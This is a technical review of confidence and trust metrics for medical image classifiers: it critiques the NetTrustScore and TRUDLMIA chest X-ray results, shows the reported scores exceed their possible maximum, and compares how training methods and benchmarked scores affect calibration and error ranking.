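The two kinds of training differed in learning rate as well as loss. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the network, was 0.1 for AUC maximisation and 0.001 for cross-entropy. He and colleagues cut the higher rate tenfold halfway through the 30 passes over the data and lowered the smaller one gradually. A network trained in small steps for a short time often has less extreme outputs, so the self-supervised models trained with cross-entropy may have had such outputs because they needed more training. A fairer comparison would tune the learning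 rate for each loss and train until neither model improved.

He and colleagues report the ordinary AUC but neither calibration nor error ranking. Readers therefore can't tell whether the higher confidence was closer to the share of right answers, or whether each model gave lower confidence to the 16 or so patients it missed than to those it classified correctly.

### False alarms and rescaled outputs

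The positive-class trust score leaves out healthy patients, so false alarms don't lower it. A model that output 1 for COVID-19 for every patient would have a perfect score, despite raising a false alarm for every healthy one. Specificity was close to 1 in the 2021 experiment, so this flaw had little effect there, but it could matter for diseases that are harder to detect.

Ma, Xi and colleagues (2022) describe a further step in the group's calculation in *Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI*. They choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, a balance of precision and sensitivity, on validation images. They then rescale outputs below the threshold to run from 0 to 0.5 and those above it from 0.5 to 1.

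Assuming that they rescale in a straight line, an output of 0.60 stays at 0.60 when the threshold is 0.50. When the threshold is 0.20, it becomes 0.75:

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.75

Rescaling has raised the confidence by 0.15, although the network and the X-ray are the same. It would also change an output of 0.20 to 0.50, even if exactly 20% of such patients had the disease. Rescaling can therefore make a well-calibrated network poorly calibrated.

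In a two-category task, NetTrustScore depends on the threshold only with rescaling. A lower threshold then raises the score of every diseased patient whose output is between 0 and 1. The papers do not give the thresholds, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference between two models' scores comes from the networks and how much from the thresholds.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

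Ma, Xi and colleagues tried to raise trust through the network's design instead of the loss. They compared Swin, a type of transformer, with two convolutional networks. A convolutional network builds its features from small neighbouring patches, while a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate different parts of an image. Swin applies attention within small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer so that information can spread across the image.

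All the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained with cross-entropy loss on a later version of COVIDx. The test set again had 200 patients with COVID-19 and 200 without. Swin-T is a smaller version of the standard Swin-B. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

| Network | Epochs | Missed patients out of 200 | Positive-class trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 200 | 10 | 0.923 |
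| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 200 | 11 | 0.922 |
| Swin-B | 30 | 16 | 0.943 |
| Swin-B | 50 | 14 | 0.959 |
| Swin-B | 100 | 15 | 0.954 |
| Swin-B | 200 | 10 | 0.963 |
| Swin-T | 50 | 19 | 0.954 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that transformers can match convolutional networks in performance while being significantly more trustworthy. ResNet-50 and the longest-trained Swin-B both missed 10 patients and produced no false positives, so the 0.040 difference in their trust scores comes from confidence. No published figure shows whether the higher confidence was more accurate.

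Swin-T missed 19 patients, almost twice as many as ResNet-50, yet its trust score was 0.031 higher. Ma and colleagues call its performance lacklustre but treat its high score as further evidence that transformers are more trustworthy. A hospital that chose Swin-T over ResNet-50 because of its trust score would miss nine more patients in every 200 and would not have fewer false alarms, since neither model produced any.

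Ma and colleagues trained only the final, classifying part of the Swin networks and left the pre-trained layers fixed. They do not say whether they did the same with the convolutional networks, so the amount of retraining may have differed as well as the architecture. Each row comes from a single training run, and they do not measure how much the score would vary between runs.

Class imbalance can't explain the lower scores of the convolutional networks here. Ma and colleagues motivate the study with the problem of overcaution about the rarer class, but their table lists 15,950 training images with COVID-19 and 13,992 without. (The two numbers add up to 29,942, while the stated total is 30,482.)

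Ma and colleagues also mapped the image regions that influenced the networks for more than 100 test images. In the three examples they publish, Swin-B's maps mainly highlighted the lungs, while ResNet-50's sometimes highlighted shoulders and arms. Parra and colleagues tried to turn this kind of evidence into a score. The maps support the case for transformers better than the confidence figures do, but Ma and colleagues did not count how often each network relied on the wrong region.

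### TRUDLMIA

Ma, He and colleagues (2022) combined their methods in a framework called TRUDLMIA, which they introduced in *A Trustworthy Framework for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Learning*. That paper covers only COVID-19, and in it they call the work "by no means a production-ready solution". A longer version, *Towards Building a Trustworthy Deep Learning Framework for Medical Image Analysis* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2023), adds tests on pneumonia and melanoma.

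Training has three stages: supervised pre-training on ImageNet, self-supervised pre-training, and AUC maximisation on the medical images. The self-supervised stage usually uses SimCLR, which, like MoCo, compares altered copies of images. Ma and colleagues added the stages one at a time to measure what each contributes, using COVIDx8B and X-rays from a pneumonia competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

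| Stages included | COVIDx sensitivity | COVIDx trust score | RSNA sensitivity | RSNA trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised pre-training | 0.870 | 0.918 | 0.413 | 0.897 |
| With self-supervised pre-training | 0.935 | 0.952 | 0.548 | 0.921 |
| With AUC maximisation as well | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.621 | 0.949 |

On COVIDx, most of the rise in the trust score came with self-supervised pre-training, which had lowered the score in the 2021 experiment with cross-entropy. AUC maximisation added only 0.002. When Ma and colleagues trained the full framework five times on different parts of the data, the score averaged 0.951 with a spread of ±1.8%, about nine times that increase. The average was slightly below the 0.952 of the single model trained without AUC maximisation. The COVIDx results therefore give no good evidence that AUC maximisation raises the trust score.

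The difference from the 2021 result supports the idea that the earlier models needed more training. In 2021, AUC maximisation raised the score of self-supervised models by 0.058 after 30 epochs. In the later experiment, models were trained for 200 epochs with each loss, and the advantage almost disappeared. The network and the self-supervised method had also changed, so longer training is only one possible reason.

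In a further comparison, the trust score varied with the pre-training method and dataset. MoCo pre-training on MIMIC-CXR followed by AUC maximisation scored 0.909, although a similar recipe had scored 0.937 in 2021. MoCo pre-training on ImageNet scored 0.937, and SimCLR pre-training on ImageNet scored 0.954. Sensitivity rose in the same order, from 0.884 to 0.930 and 0.950.

Ma and colleagues also looked at maps in which test images with similar features lie close together. AUC maximisation produced tighter clusters, which they interpret as greater confidence and therefore greater trustworthiness. But a network can place a COVID-19 image deep inside the healthy cluster and so misclassify it with high confidence.

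For two patients, they examined which regions influenced the networks, with help from a co-author who is a clinician. After AUC maximisation, the highlighted regions lay more consistently inside the lungs. However, these regions did not reliably match signs of COVID-19 pneumonia, and versions without AUC maximisation sometimes did better.

In the University of Waterloo's publicity article *Better diagnosing diseases with the help of AI*, Wong says that TRUDLMIA models surpass specialised ones "in terms of both performance and trust". This claim goes further than the paper's data. The paper compares its best COVID-19 model with two specialised models, COVID-Net CXR-2 and CXR-3, but gives no trust score for either of those two.

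### Scores above the possible maximum

The 2023 paper's headline figures, gains of up to 21% in performance and up to 5% in trust, come from the RSNA results. These trust scores are too high for the sensitivities beside them. The best possible case is a model that is completely confident about every patient it detects and only 50% confident about every patient it misses. This gives

highest possible score = sensitivity × 1 + (1 − sensitivity) × 0.5

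A sensitivity of 0.621 limits the score to 0.621 + 0.379 × 0.5 = 0.81, but Ma and colleagues report 0.949. The four scores in the 2021 paper and the COVIDx scores for TRUDLMIA are all below their limits. The scores that exceed them are:

| Model | Sensitivity | Highest possible score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, COVIDx | 0.905 | 0.9525 | 0.954 |
| Supervised pre-training, RSNA | 0.413 | 0.71 | 0.897 |
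| With self-supervised pre-training, RSNA | 0.548 | 0.77 | 0.921 |
| With AUC maximisation as well, RSNA | 0.621 | 0.81 | 0.949 |

The excess for Swin-T is tiny and could come from a small error, but the RSNA scores are 0.14 to 0.19 too high, which rounding can't explain.

One possible explanation is that the calculation used the rescaled output itself as the model's confidence, instead of the model's confidence in its answer. For example, a patient with pneumonia might have a rescaled output of 0.05. The model's confidence in its answer, "no pneumonia", is then 0.95, and the miss should score 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If the output itself were used as the confidence, the same miss would score 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The most confident misses would then get the highest trust scores, and the score would measure how extreme the outputs were for diseased patients, whether or not the model was right. Ma and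 colleagues write that rescaling "allows us to express model confidence", which could mean either kind of confidence. Every score in the papers is compatible with the output itself having been used.

The score may instead have included other patients. Counting the whole RSNA test set would raise the limits, because most patients were healthy and the models classified about 97% of them correctly. The sensitivity, specificity and precision in the first two RSNA rows fit a test set in which about 32% of patients had pneumonia. The limits for the whole test set would then be about 0.90, 0.91 and 0.93, so the reported 0.921 and 0.949 would still be too high. An average over healthy patients alone, or over detected patients alone, could reach all three scores.

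The sensitivities and trust scores may also come from different models, thresholds or test images. Elsewhere in the paper, Ma and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.823 for their RSNA model instead of 0.621. Even with the higher sensitivity, the trust score could not exceed 0.91, and a score of 0.949 would require a sensitivity of at least 0.898. They report the 0.823 with a precision of 0.913 and an accuracy of 0.873, which fit a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, not one in which 32% are sick.

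The published description of the data doesn't resolve this. It lists 4,527 RSNA test images and gives the number with pneumonia as "Unknown", although calculating sensitivity or question-answer trust requires the true diagnoses. In the RSNA row for AUC maximisation, the precision for pneumonia implies that 28% of the patients were sick, but the precision for healthy patients implies 35%, so at least one figure in that row must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

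The papers do not give enough detail to decide between these explanations. The same uncertainty affects the COVIDx results, because all of those scores would also be possible if confident misses earned high trust. In that case, the rise in 2021 could partly reflect the models becoming more confident about the patients they missed. The outputs for each test image, the true diagnoses and the thresholds would settle the question.

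### Code, corrections and later uses

The loss function is publicly available in LibAUC, a software library released by Yuan and colleagues. The trust calculations are harder to check. In the 2023 paper, the researchers promise to release their best models, but the data statement links only to the image collections. The journal's page for *Towards Building a Trustworthy Deep Learning Framework for Medical Image Analysis* had no correction notice in March 2026, nor did the journal record of *Performance or Trust?* in April 2026.

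In the published reviews of the paper by Ma and colleagues, neither reviewer questioned the trust formula. One asked for tests on more data sets. The other called some improvements marginal, asked why the group had not used cross-validation, and suggested publishing the models on GitHub. This reviewer also described balanced test sets in the first two data tables. In the published paper, the second of these tables lists the RSNA diagnoses as unknown, so it may have changed during revision.

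Other researchers have since used the metrics from Wong and colleagues. *A deep learning model for burn depth classification using ultrasound imaging* (2022) includes NetTrustScore in its evaluation, and *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (2022) uses it to try to raise trustworthiness with additional training data.

*Deep Learning for Video-Based Assessment of Endotracheal Intubation Skills* (2024) applies the trust score to a model that grades videos of clinicians inserting a breathing tube, and reports it separately for right and wrong answers. In one task, the wrong answers scored below 0.2, so by the formula the model's average confidence in them was above 0.8. A supervisor who relied on that confidence to find grading mistakes would miss many of them.

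*Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze* (2025) compares a similar model with a version that also learns from where people look. With gaze data, the trust score rose from 0.741 to 0.906 for successful procedures and fell from 0.943 to 0.935 for unsuccessful ones. The study requires a score above 0.8 for trustworthiness. By the ceiling formula, a model could meet that requirement for successful procedures while misclassifying almost 40% of them.

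## How accuracy, calibration and error ranking move under other training methods

The chest X-ray experiments used a score that combines accuracy and confidence to measure the effect of a change in training. Other studies have measured accuracy, calibration and error ranking separately under different training methods. Their results show whether the three usually improve together, but most of the studies used everyday photographs, so the effects may differ in size on X-rays.

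### The gap between real and perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a real model with an imaginary one that gives the same answers but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the model's accuracy is a and it answers a share c of the cases, the imaginary model's accuracy on those cases is

1 if c is at most a, and a / c if c is larger than a

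The selective-classification gap is this value minus the real model's accuracy on the cases it answers. The pneumonia model from the 100-patient example is right 88% of the time, and 57 of its 60 most confident answers are right, or 95%. With perfect ranking, its 60 most confident answers would all be right, so the gap at 60% coverage is 5 percentage points. Averaging the gap over all levels of coverage gives a single number for the model.

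Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- Bayes noise is uncertainty that no model could remove, as with the faint shadows that look the same in patients with and without pneumonia.
- Approximation error arises when the model gives a worse answer than the best possible classifier would, for example because the network is too small.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong cases to answer.
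- Statistical noise comes from measuring the gap on a limited number of cases. Halving it takes four times as many.
- A remainder covers imperfect optimisation during training and distribution shift.

They prove that the gap is at most the sum of the five parts. The sum can be larger than the gap, so the parts are not shares of it. For example, the gap is always zero at 100% coverage, but the faint shadows are as ambiguous as before.

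The printed formula for approximation error needs a correction. With two categories, it uses the difference between the chance that the model's answer is right and the chance that the patient has the disease. For a patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia, the sensible answer "no pneumonia" adds 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 to the error, while "pneumonia" adds nothing. The bound holds if the formula instead uses the difference between the model's chance of being right and the best possible classifier's chance.

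Rabanser and Papernot varied the sources of the gap one at a time to isolate their effects. On an artificial task of separating two interlocking crescents of points, the gap grew as they blurred the crescents into each other and shrank when they replaced a straight dividing line with a small neural network. On real photographs, the gap was larger for images whose labels people disagreed about. According to Rabanser's thesis, the average gap on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.004 for clean images to 0.106 for the most heavily corrupted ones. The gap also widened on tissue images used to detect cancer when the test images came from a different hospital.

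Like the AUGRC, the average gap depends on accuracy as well as ranking. By the formula for perfect ranking, a model with accuracy a and completely random confidence has an average gap of −a × ln(a), which is 0.11 at 88% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%. A training method can therefore shrink the gap by raising accuracy alone.

### What rescaling confidence can repair

Rescaling can change the gap only if it changes the order of the confidences. Temperature scaling can't do this in a two-category task with a threshold of 0.5, but with three or more categories it can reverse the order of two cases. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one case has raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Without scaling, the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first case ranks higher. At a temperature of 3, they become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher.

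Rabanser and Papernot's measurements are better evidence of how often such swaps happen than their argument that swaps are very rare because two cases tie only at isolated temperatures. That conclusion doesn't follow, since a pair swaps if it ties at any temperature between 1 and the chosen one. Rabanser's thesis gives the average gap and ECE for three networks on CIFAR-100. Self-adaptive training replaces doubtful labels during training, and the ensemble averages the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points.

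| Method | Small network: gap | ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax output | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

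For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but barely changed the gap. Self-adaptive training narrowed the gap more but reduced calibration error much less.

Earlier studies disagree about whether temperature scaling improves error ranking. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that it hardly helped, even when they used the test set to choose the best temperature. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found that it usually helped, often by a lot, across 523 published ImageNet classifiers.

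The temperatures may explain the disagreement. In the survey, the models that improved tended to have a temperature below 1, which raises confidence, while models with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. Ordinary training usually makes networks overconfident, so the networks in the 2023 experiments probably needed temperatures above 1. Many published ImageNet models, by contrast, were trained in ways that lower confidence. Neither study tested this explanation. Temperature also has no effect on error ranking when a model chooses the more probable of two diagnoses.

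Some calibration methods make ranking worse. Histogram binning sorts answers into bins by confidence and gives every answer in a bin the same new value, which erases any order within the bin. Rabanser's thesis listed a form of binning among the methods that could improve ranking, but Rabanser and Papernot now advise against it. A developer who compared methods by ECE alone could easily choose binning.

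### Label smoothing and mixup

Label smoothing and mixup are common ways to raise accuracy by making a network fit its training labels less closely. Label smoothing takes a small share α of each label's weight and spreads it equally over all the categories. With two categories and α = 0.1, the target for an image of pneumonia becomes 0.95 for pneumonia and 0.05 for no pneumonia. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions.

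Zhu and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training and with focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies well. They trained each network three times, and the table shows the average AUROC for failure detection for one network, ResNet-110. The accuracies are calculated from two published measures whose difference depends only on accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy | AUROC for failure detection | CIFAR-100: accuracy | AUROC for failure detection |
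|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 0.908 | 72.1% | 0.850 |
| Mixup | 94.2% | 0.869 | 73.9% | 0.840 |
| Label smoothing | 93.9% | 0.819 | 72.5% | 0.829 |
| Focal loss | 93.2% | 0.907 | 72.0% | 0.842 |

On CIFAR-10, mixup raised accuracy by about half a point and cut the ECE from 0.041 to 0.030, but it made the model's confidence less useful for identifying errors. A hospital that chose the mixup model on accuracy and calibration alone, then used its confidence to decide which cases to refer, would have been worse off at many cut-offs. Focal loss reduced the ECE even more, to 0.016. It left error ranking almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and made it slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

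Mixup and label smoothing improved the overall ECE by lowering confidence, but Zhu and colleagues found that both methods lowered it too much for right answers. Label smoothing also made the confidences of right and wrong answers overlap more.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested label smoothing on larger tasks in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on ImageNet, and another network to label every pixel of street scenes, changing only α between runs. Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks answered every case, but raised it when they answered only the cases with the highest confidence. If the error rate had to be at most 1%, as a hospital might require, the smoothed networks could have answered almost no ImageNet cases.

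The harm was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of object and counted the errors among the 9,088 most confident answers, the top 10%.

| Label smoothing (α) | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Share of the 9,088 answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
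| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Label smoothing would not disturb the ranking if a network learned its targets perfectly, because it shrinks every probability in the same way. Real networks learn some kinds of image better than others, so two answers with the same confidence can have different chances of being right. Xia and colleagues show that, compared with ordinary training, label smoothing pushes down the highest raw output with a force of

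α × (chance that the answer is right − 1 / number of categories)

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 categories, the force is about 0.09 for an answer with a 90% chance of being right and 0.05 for one with a 50% chance, so it reduces confidence more in the answer that is more likely to be right.

Xia and colleagues recommend logit normalisation, a fix that requires no retraining. It subtracts the mean from a case's raw outputs, divides them by their overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence score. The method largely reversed the damage on ImageNet and the street scenes, but did little for networks trained without label smoothing.

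The repair can't work in this form for a model that chooses between two diagnoses. If the raw outputs are 3 and 1, subtracting their mean leaves 1 and −1, and if they are 9 and 1, it leaves 4 and −4. Dividing each pair by its overall size then gives the same two values, so every patient gets the same score. A hospital with such a model would do better to ask the developer whether they trained it with label smoothing, which papers do not always mention.

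### Methods that improve ranking

Ensembles have the most consistent record. In the CIFAR-100 table, they had the smallest gap for all three networks and roughly halved the ECE of the two larger ones. The table gives no accuracies, so some of the smaller gap may come from higher accuracy. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021), an older ImageNet comparison of eight methods, also placed ensembles among the two best for both familiar and unfamiliar categories.

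Another experiment supports the idea that ensembles improve the ranking itself. Rabanser and Papernot trained a second network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its inner features, much as ConfidNet estimates the true-class probability. On CIFAR-100, when the classifier was a single network, the second network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew during training, with or without temperature scaling. When the classifier was an ensemble, this advantage stayed near zero, so the ensemble's confidence already contained most of what the second network could learn.

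Privacy protection can cancel the benefit of using an ensemble. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one person in its data, which a hospital might want for patient records. The members of an ensemble have to share one privacy budget, so each needs more noise than a single network would. In a separate set of experiments on CIFAR-10 without privacy protection, Rabanser's thesis reports an average gap of 0.007 for an ensemble and 0.019 for a single network. Under the strictest protection, the gaps were 0.222 for the ensemble and 0.205 for the single network.

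Distillation trains a student network to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in one training method. Distillation improved both ECE and the AUROC for failure detection more than any other method in these comparisons, including pre-training on a larger data set. Students often did better than their teachers, even when the teacher was poor on both measures, and Galil and colleagues could not explain why.

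Zhu and colleagues proposed training a network towards a flat minimum, where small changes to its weights barely affect its loss. Right answers should then have a wider margin over wrong ones. Combining two techniques for finding flat minima improved both calibration and error ranking in their tests. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benefit also holds when some categories are rare and when the test images differ from the training images, both of which are common in medicine.

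The 2024 paper also describes "reliable overfitting", in which error ranking peaks during training and then gets worse. A developer who decides when to stop training by accuracy alone may miss that peak. Comparisons of training losses, including those on chest X-rays, can therefore depend on how long each network trained.

### Larger and pre-trained models

Making a network larger usually raises its accuracy, but Galil and colleagues found no general rule for how its confidence changes. Across the 523 models, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was close to zero. Within a single architecture family it was often strong, but it was positive in some families and negative in others. Larger networks in the DLA family ranked errors better but were less well calibrated, while larger XCiT networks were better calibrated but ranked errors worse.

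The most accurate model can be a poor choice for selective classification. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than the small vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. The transformer exceeded 95% whenever it classified fewer than half of the images. Two training choices may have contributed. Xia and colleagues cite EfficientNet-V2 as a model that uses label smoothing by default, and the "SAM" in the transformer's name refers to a training method for finding flat minima.

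More pre-training data did not guarantee better ranking either. Plex L, a transformer pre-trained on 4 billion images and designed partly to give good uncertainty estimates, had a failure-detection AUROC of 0.877. The best transformer in the survey reached 0.885 with fewer parameters and far less pre-training data, and it answered 47% of ImageNet images with 99% accuracy. Other transformers with similar architectures did much worse, so the training recipe evidently matters, although Galil and colleagues could not identify which part of it was responsible.

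Their survey covers models published by early 2023. Rabanser and Papernot added a small test of newer language models, comparing the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 74.5% and the average gap fell from 0.107 to 0.082. They conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap.

Higher accuracy alone can account for that reduction. If confidence had been random, the gap would still have fallen from 0.308 to 0.219. The actual gap was 35% of the random-confidence gap for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it was 35% for both models. The larger model was more accurate, but there is no sign in these figures that its confidence was better at identifying wrong answers.

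### AUC maximisation

The chest X-ray papers do not report the calibration of networks trained by AUC maximisation, but the loss they used does not ensure good calibration. The loss stays the same when the same amount is subtracted from every output, because neither the variances within the classes nor the gap between their averages changes. The outputs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 in the earlier example could all fall by 0.1 and still give a loss of 0.27, although the two sets can't both be accurate probabilities.

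The overall level of the outputs also affects error ranking, but not the AUC. Suppose two patients have outputs of 0.80 and 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50. The model answers "pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.80 and "no pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.70. If every output were 0.15 lower, the answers would be the same, but the confidences would be 0.65 and 0.85, so the model would be less sure of the first answer than of the second. Training that ranks patients well therefore doesn't guarantee a good ranking of errors.

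The loss does influence how far apart the outputs are, and it favours overconfidence. Suppose that half of all patients have pneumonia, and that a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of them and 20% of the others. Accurate outputs would be 0.80 for patients with a shadow and 0.20 for those without. If t is the difference between the two outputs, the variance within each class is 0.16t² and the gap between the averages is 0.6t, so the loss is

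0.32t² + (1 − 0.6t)²

This is lowest when t is about 0.88, for example with outputs of 0.94 and 0.06. The model would then be 94% confident in answers that are right only 80% of the time. Cross-entropy would be lowest at the accurate values. Moving from the accurate outputs to the exaggerated ones would raise the positive-class trust score from 0.68 to 0.76 without changing accuracy, AUC or error ranking.

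This calculation assumes unlimited training data and a network that can produce any output, so a real network's overconfidence may be higher or lower. A hospital could use its own labelled cases to fit a rising curve that converts the outputs into probabilities, which would correct them without changing the AUC.

### Effects side by side

The table lists the direction of each effect. A dash means the studies above do not establish the direction. The last row comes from the calculation for AUC maximisation, not from an experiment.

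| Method | Accuracy | Calibration | Error ranking | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Same | Usually better | Same with two categories, mixed results with more | Rabanser and Papernot; Galil and colleagues |
| Label smoothing | Slightly better | Better overall | Worse | Xia and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |
| Mixup | Better | Better | Worse | Zhu and colleagues |
| Focal loss | Slightly worse | Better | Same or slightly worse | Zhu and colleagues |
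| Ensembles | – | Better | Better, except under strict privacy protection | Rabanser and Papernot; Rabanser |
| Distillation | – | Better | Better | Galil and colleagues |
| Flat minima | – | Better | Better | Zhu and colleagues |
| Larger models | Usually better | Depends on the architecture | Depends on the architecture | Galil and colleagues |
| AUC maximisation | – | Overconfidence likely | No guarantee | Calculation |

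## Benchmark comparisons of scores at finding a classifier's errors

A hospital that has bought a classifier usually can't retrain it, but it may be able to choose which score appears beside each answer. Benchmarks can help with that choice. Researchers keep the classifier fixed, compute several scores for the same test cases, and measure how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones.

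In the 100-patient example, every score would be tested on the same 100 answers, 12 of them wrong, so a higher AUROC for failure detection could come only from a better ranking. The usual baseline is the classifier's own softmax confidence, which needs no extra data and almost no computing, so another score is worth using only if it does clearly better.

Some methods don't fit this design because they change the classifier's predictions as well as the trust scores. An ensemble corrects some of a single network's errors, and the remaining errors may be easier or harder to find.

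### Nine scores on six medical data sets

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six collections of medical images. Three collections contain 28-by-28-pixel images of colon tissue, kidney cells, and CT scans of organs. The other three contain chest X-rays from the RSNA pneumonia competition, breast ultrasound scans, and retinal photographs of people screened for diabetic eye disease.

Besides softmax confidence, the nearest-neighbour trust score and ConfidNet, they tested six methods:

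- DOCTOR uses the sum of the squared probabilities of all categories, instead of the highest probability.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs the network ten times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs.
- The Laplace approximation and SWAG average over many plausible settings of the network's weights.
- An ensemble averages three separately trained networks.
- DUQ is a network that classifies images by their distance from the centre of each category.

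For each data set, they used the same architecture for every score and trained every model with dropout, so that differences in training would not be mistaken for differences between scores.

None of the other eight scores consistently beat softmax confidence. Bernhardt and colleagues got the same result with two other architectures, leaving out the three methods that needed the most extra training. With two diagnoses and a threshold of 0.5, DOCTOR could not have beaten softmax confidence because both scores rank patients in the same order. DOCTOR uses the sum of the squared probabilities, which is c² + (1 − c)² for a confidence of c, and this sum rises with c because c is at least 0.5.

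The nearest-neighbour trust score did well on four data sets but fell significantly behind on two others, kidney cells and pneumonia. Maps of the network's features showed that the categories overlapped more in these two data sets, so neighbouring cases provided little extra information. The pneumonia task is the one most like the doctor's "no pneumonia" answer.

Ensembles were more accurate but did not consistently rank errors better. Their strong results in the training studies were mainly on a measure that also improves with accuracy.

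The scores found errors much better than chance, with AUROCs above 0.75 on every data set. Bernhardt and colleagues also set a cut-off that accepts 80% of the correct predictions and measured the share of errors it accepts. They describe this share as very high for most data sets.

If a score has an AUROC of 0.75 and its values for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that accepts 80% of the right answers also accepts about 46% of the wrong ones. By this rough calculation, a radiologist checking the pneumonia model would reread the 24 or so of every 100 X-rays that fall below the cut-off and find six or seven of the 12 errors, while the other five or six would go unnoticed.

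Some of the comparisons are imprecise. The breast ultrasound test set had about 156 scans, of which the standard model misclassified about 40. With so few misclassified scans, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. DUQ was also at a disadvantage on this dataset, because Bernhardt and colleagues could not find settings that gave it competitive accuracy. It classified only 56% of the scans correctly, compared with 74% for the standard model.

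### Damaged images, new hospitals and new categories

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, widened the test to distribution shift. They argue that a score meant to catch a classifier's failures should face the range of conditions that cause them. Their benchmark covers six image collections and includes three kinds of change:

- damage to the image, with 15 types such as blur and noise, each at five strengths
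- new varieties of a known category, such as a breed of ape missing from the training data, or tissue images from another hospital
- new categories, for which every possible answer is wrong

They reached almost the same conclusion as Bernhardt and colleagues. Softmax confidence was the best score or close to it on all the ordinary test sets and under the first two kinds of change. However, this conclusion is based on whichever of two versions of the baseline did better. One was the plain softmax output, and the other averaged the output over 50 runs with dropout, which takes far more computing.

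Images from new categories were the exception. When a transformer trained on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 received photographs from another collection, a score based on distance in feature space did better than softmax, but it did worse on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. A hospital might therefore use a distance score to reject a knee X-ray sent to a chest X-ray classifier, but still rely on softmax to find errors among ordinary chest X-rays.

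Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can worsen the results of the softmax baseline. A network's confidence may be 0.9999999999, which a computer stores as exactly 1 at the usual 32-bit precision. With the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the test images, and the score could no longer rank them. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for failure detection from 0.86 to 0.95. A comparison that ignores this problem could make a new score look better than softmax only because the softmax values were rounded. A product that displays confidence as a whole percentage creates many more ties.

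### How the summary measure can mislead

Jaeger and colleagues wanted a single measure that could also compare methods that change the classifier, so they chose the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower values are better. To compute it, researchers sort the answers from most to least confident, calculate the error rate for the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and average these rates. The AUROC for failure detection is unsuitable for this comparison because a method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to find and so raise the AUROC.

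Suppose a model gives ten answers and its only error is in sixth place. The running error rate is 0 for the first five answers, then 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 1/10. The ten rates average 0.065. The table compares this model, B, with three others.

| Model | Places of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC for failure detection | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 10 | 70% | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.045 |
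| B | 6 | 90% | 0.56 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| C | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.100 |
| D | 4, 5 | 80% | 0.38 | 0.194 | 0.163 | 0.120 |

Model A's confidence scores rank its errors perfectly, while model B's do barely better than chance. The two models have the same AURC because B makes fewer errors. The AURC is therefore reasonable for comparing whole systems, but not for deciding which confidence score better identifies errors.

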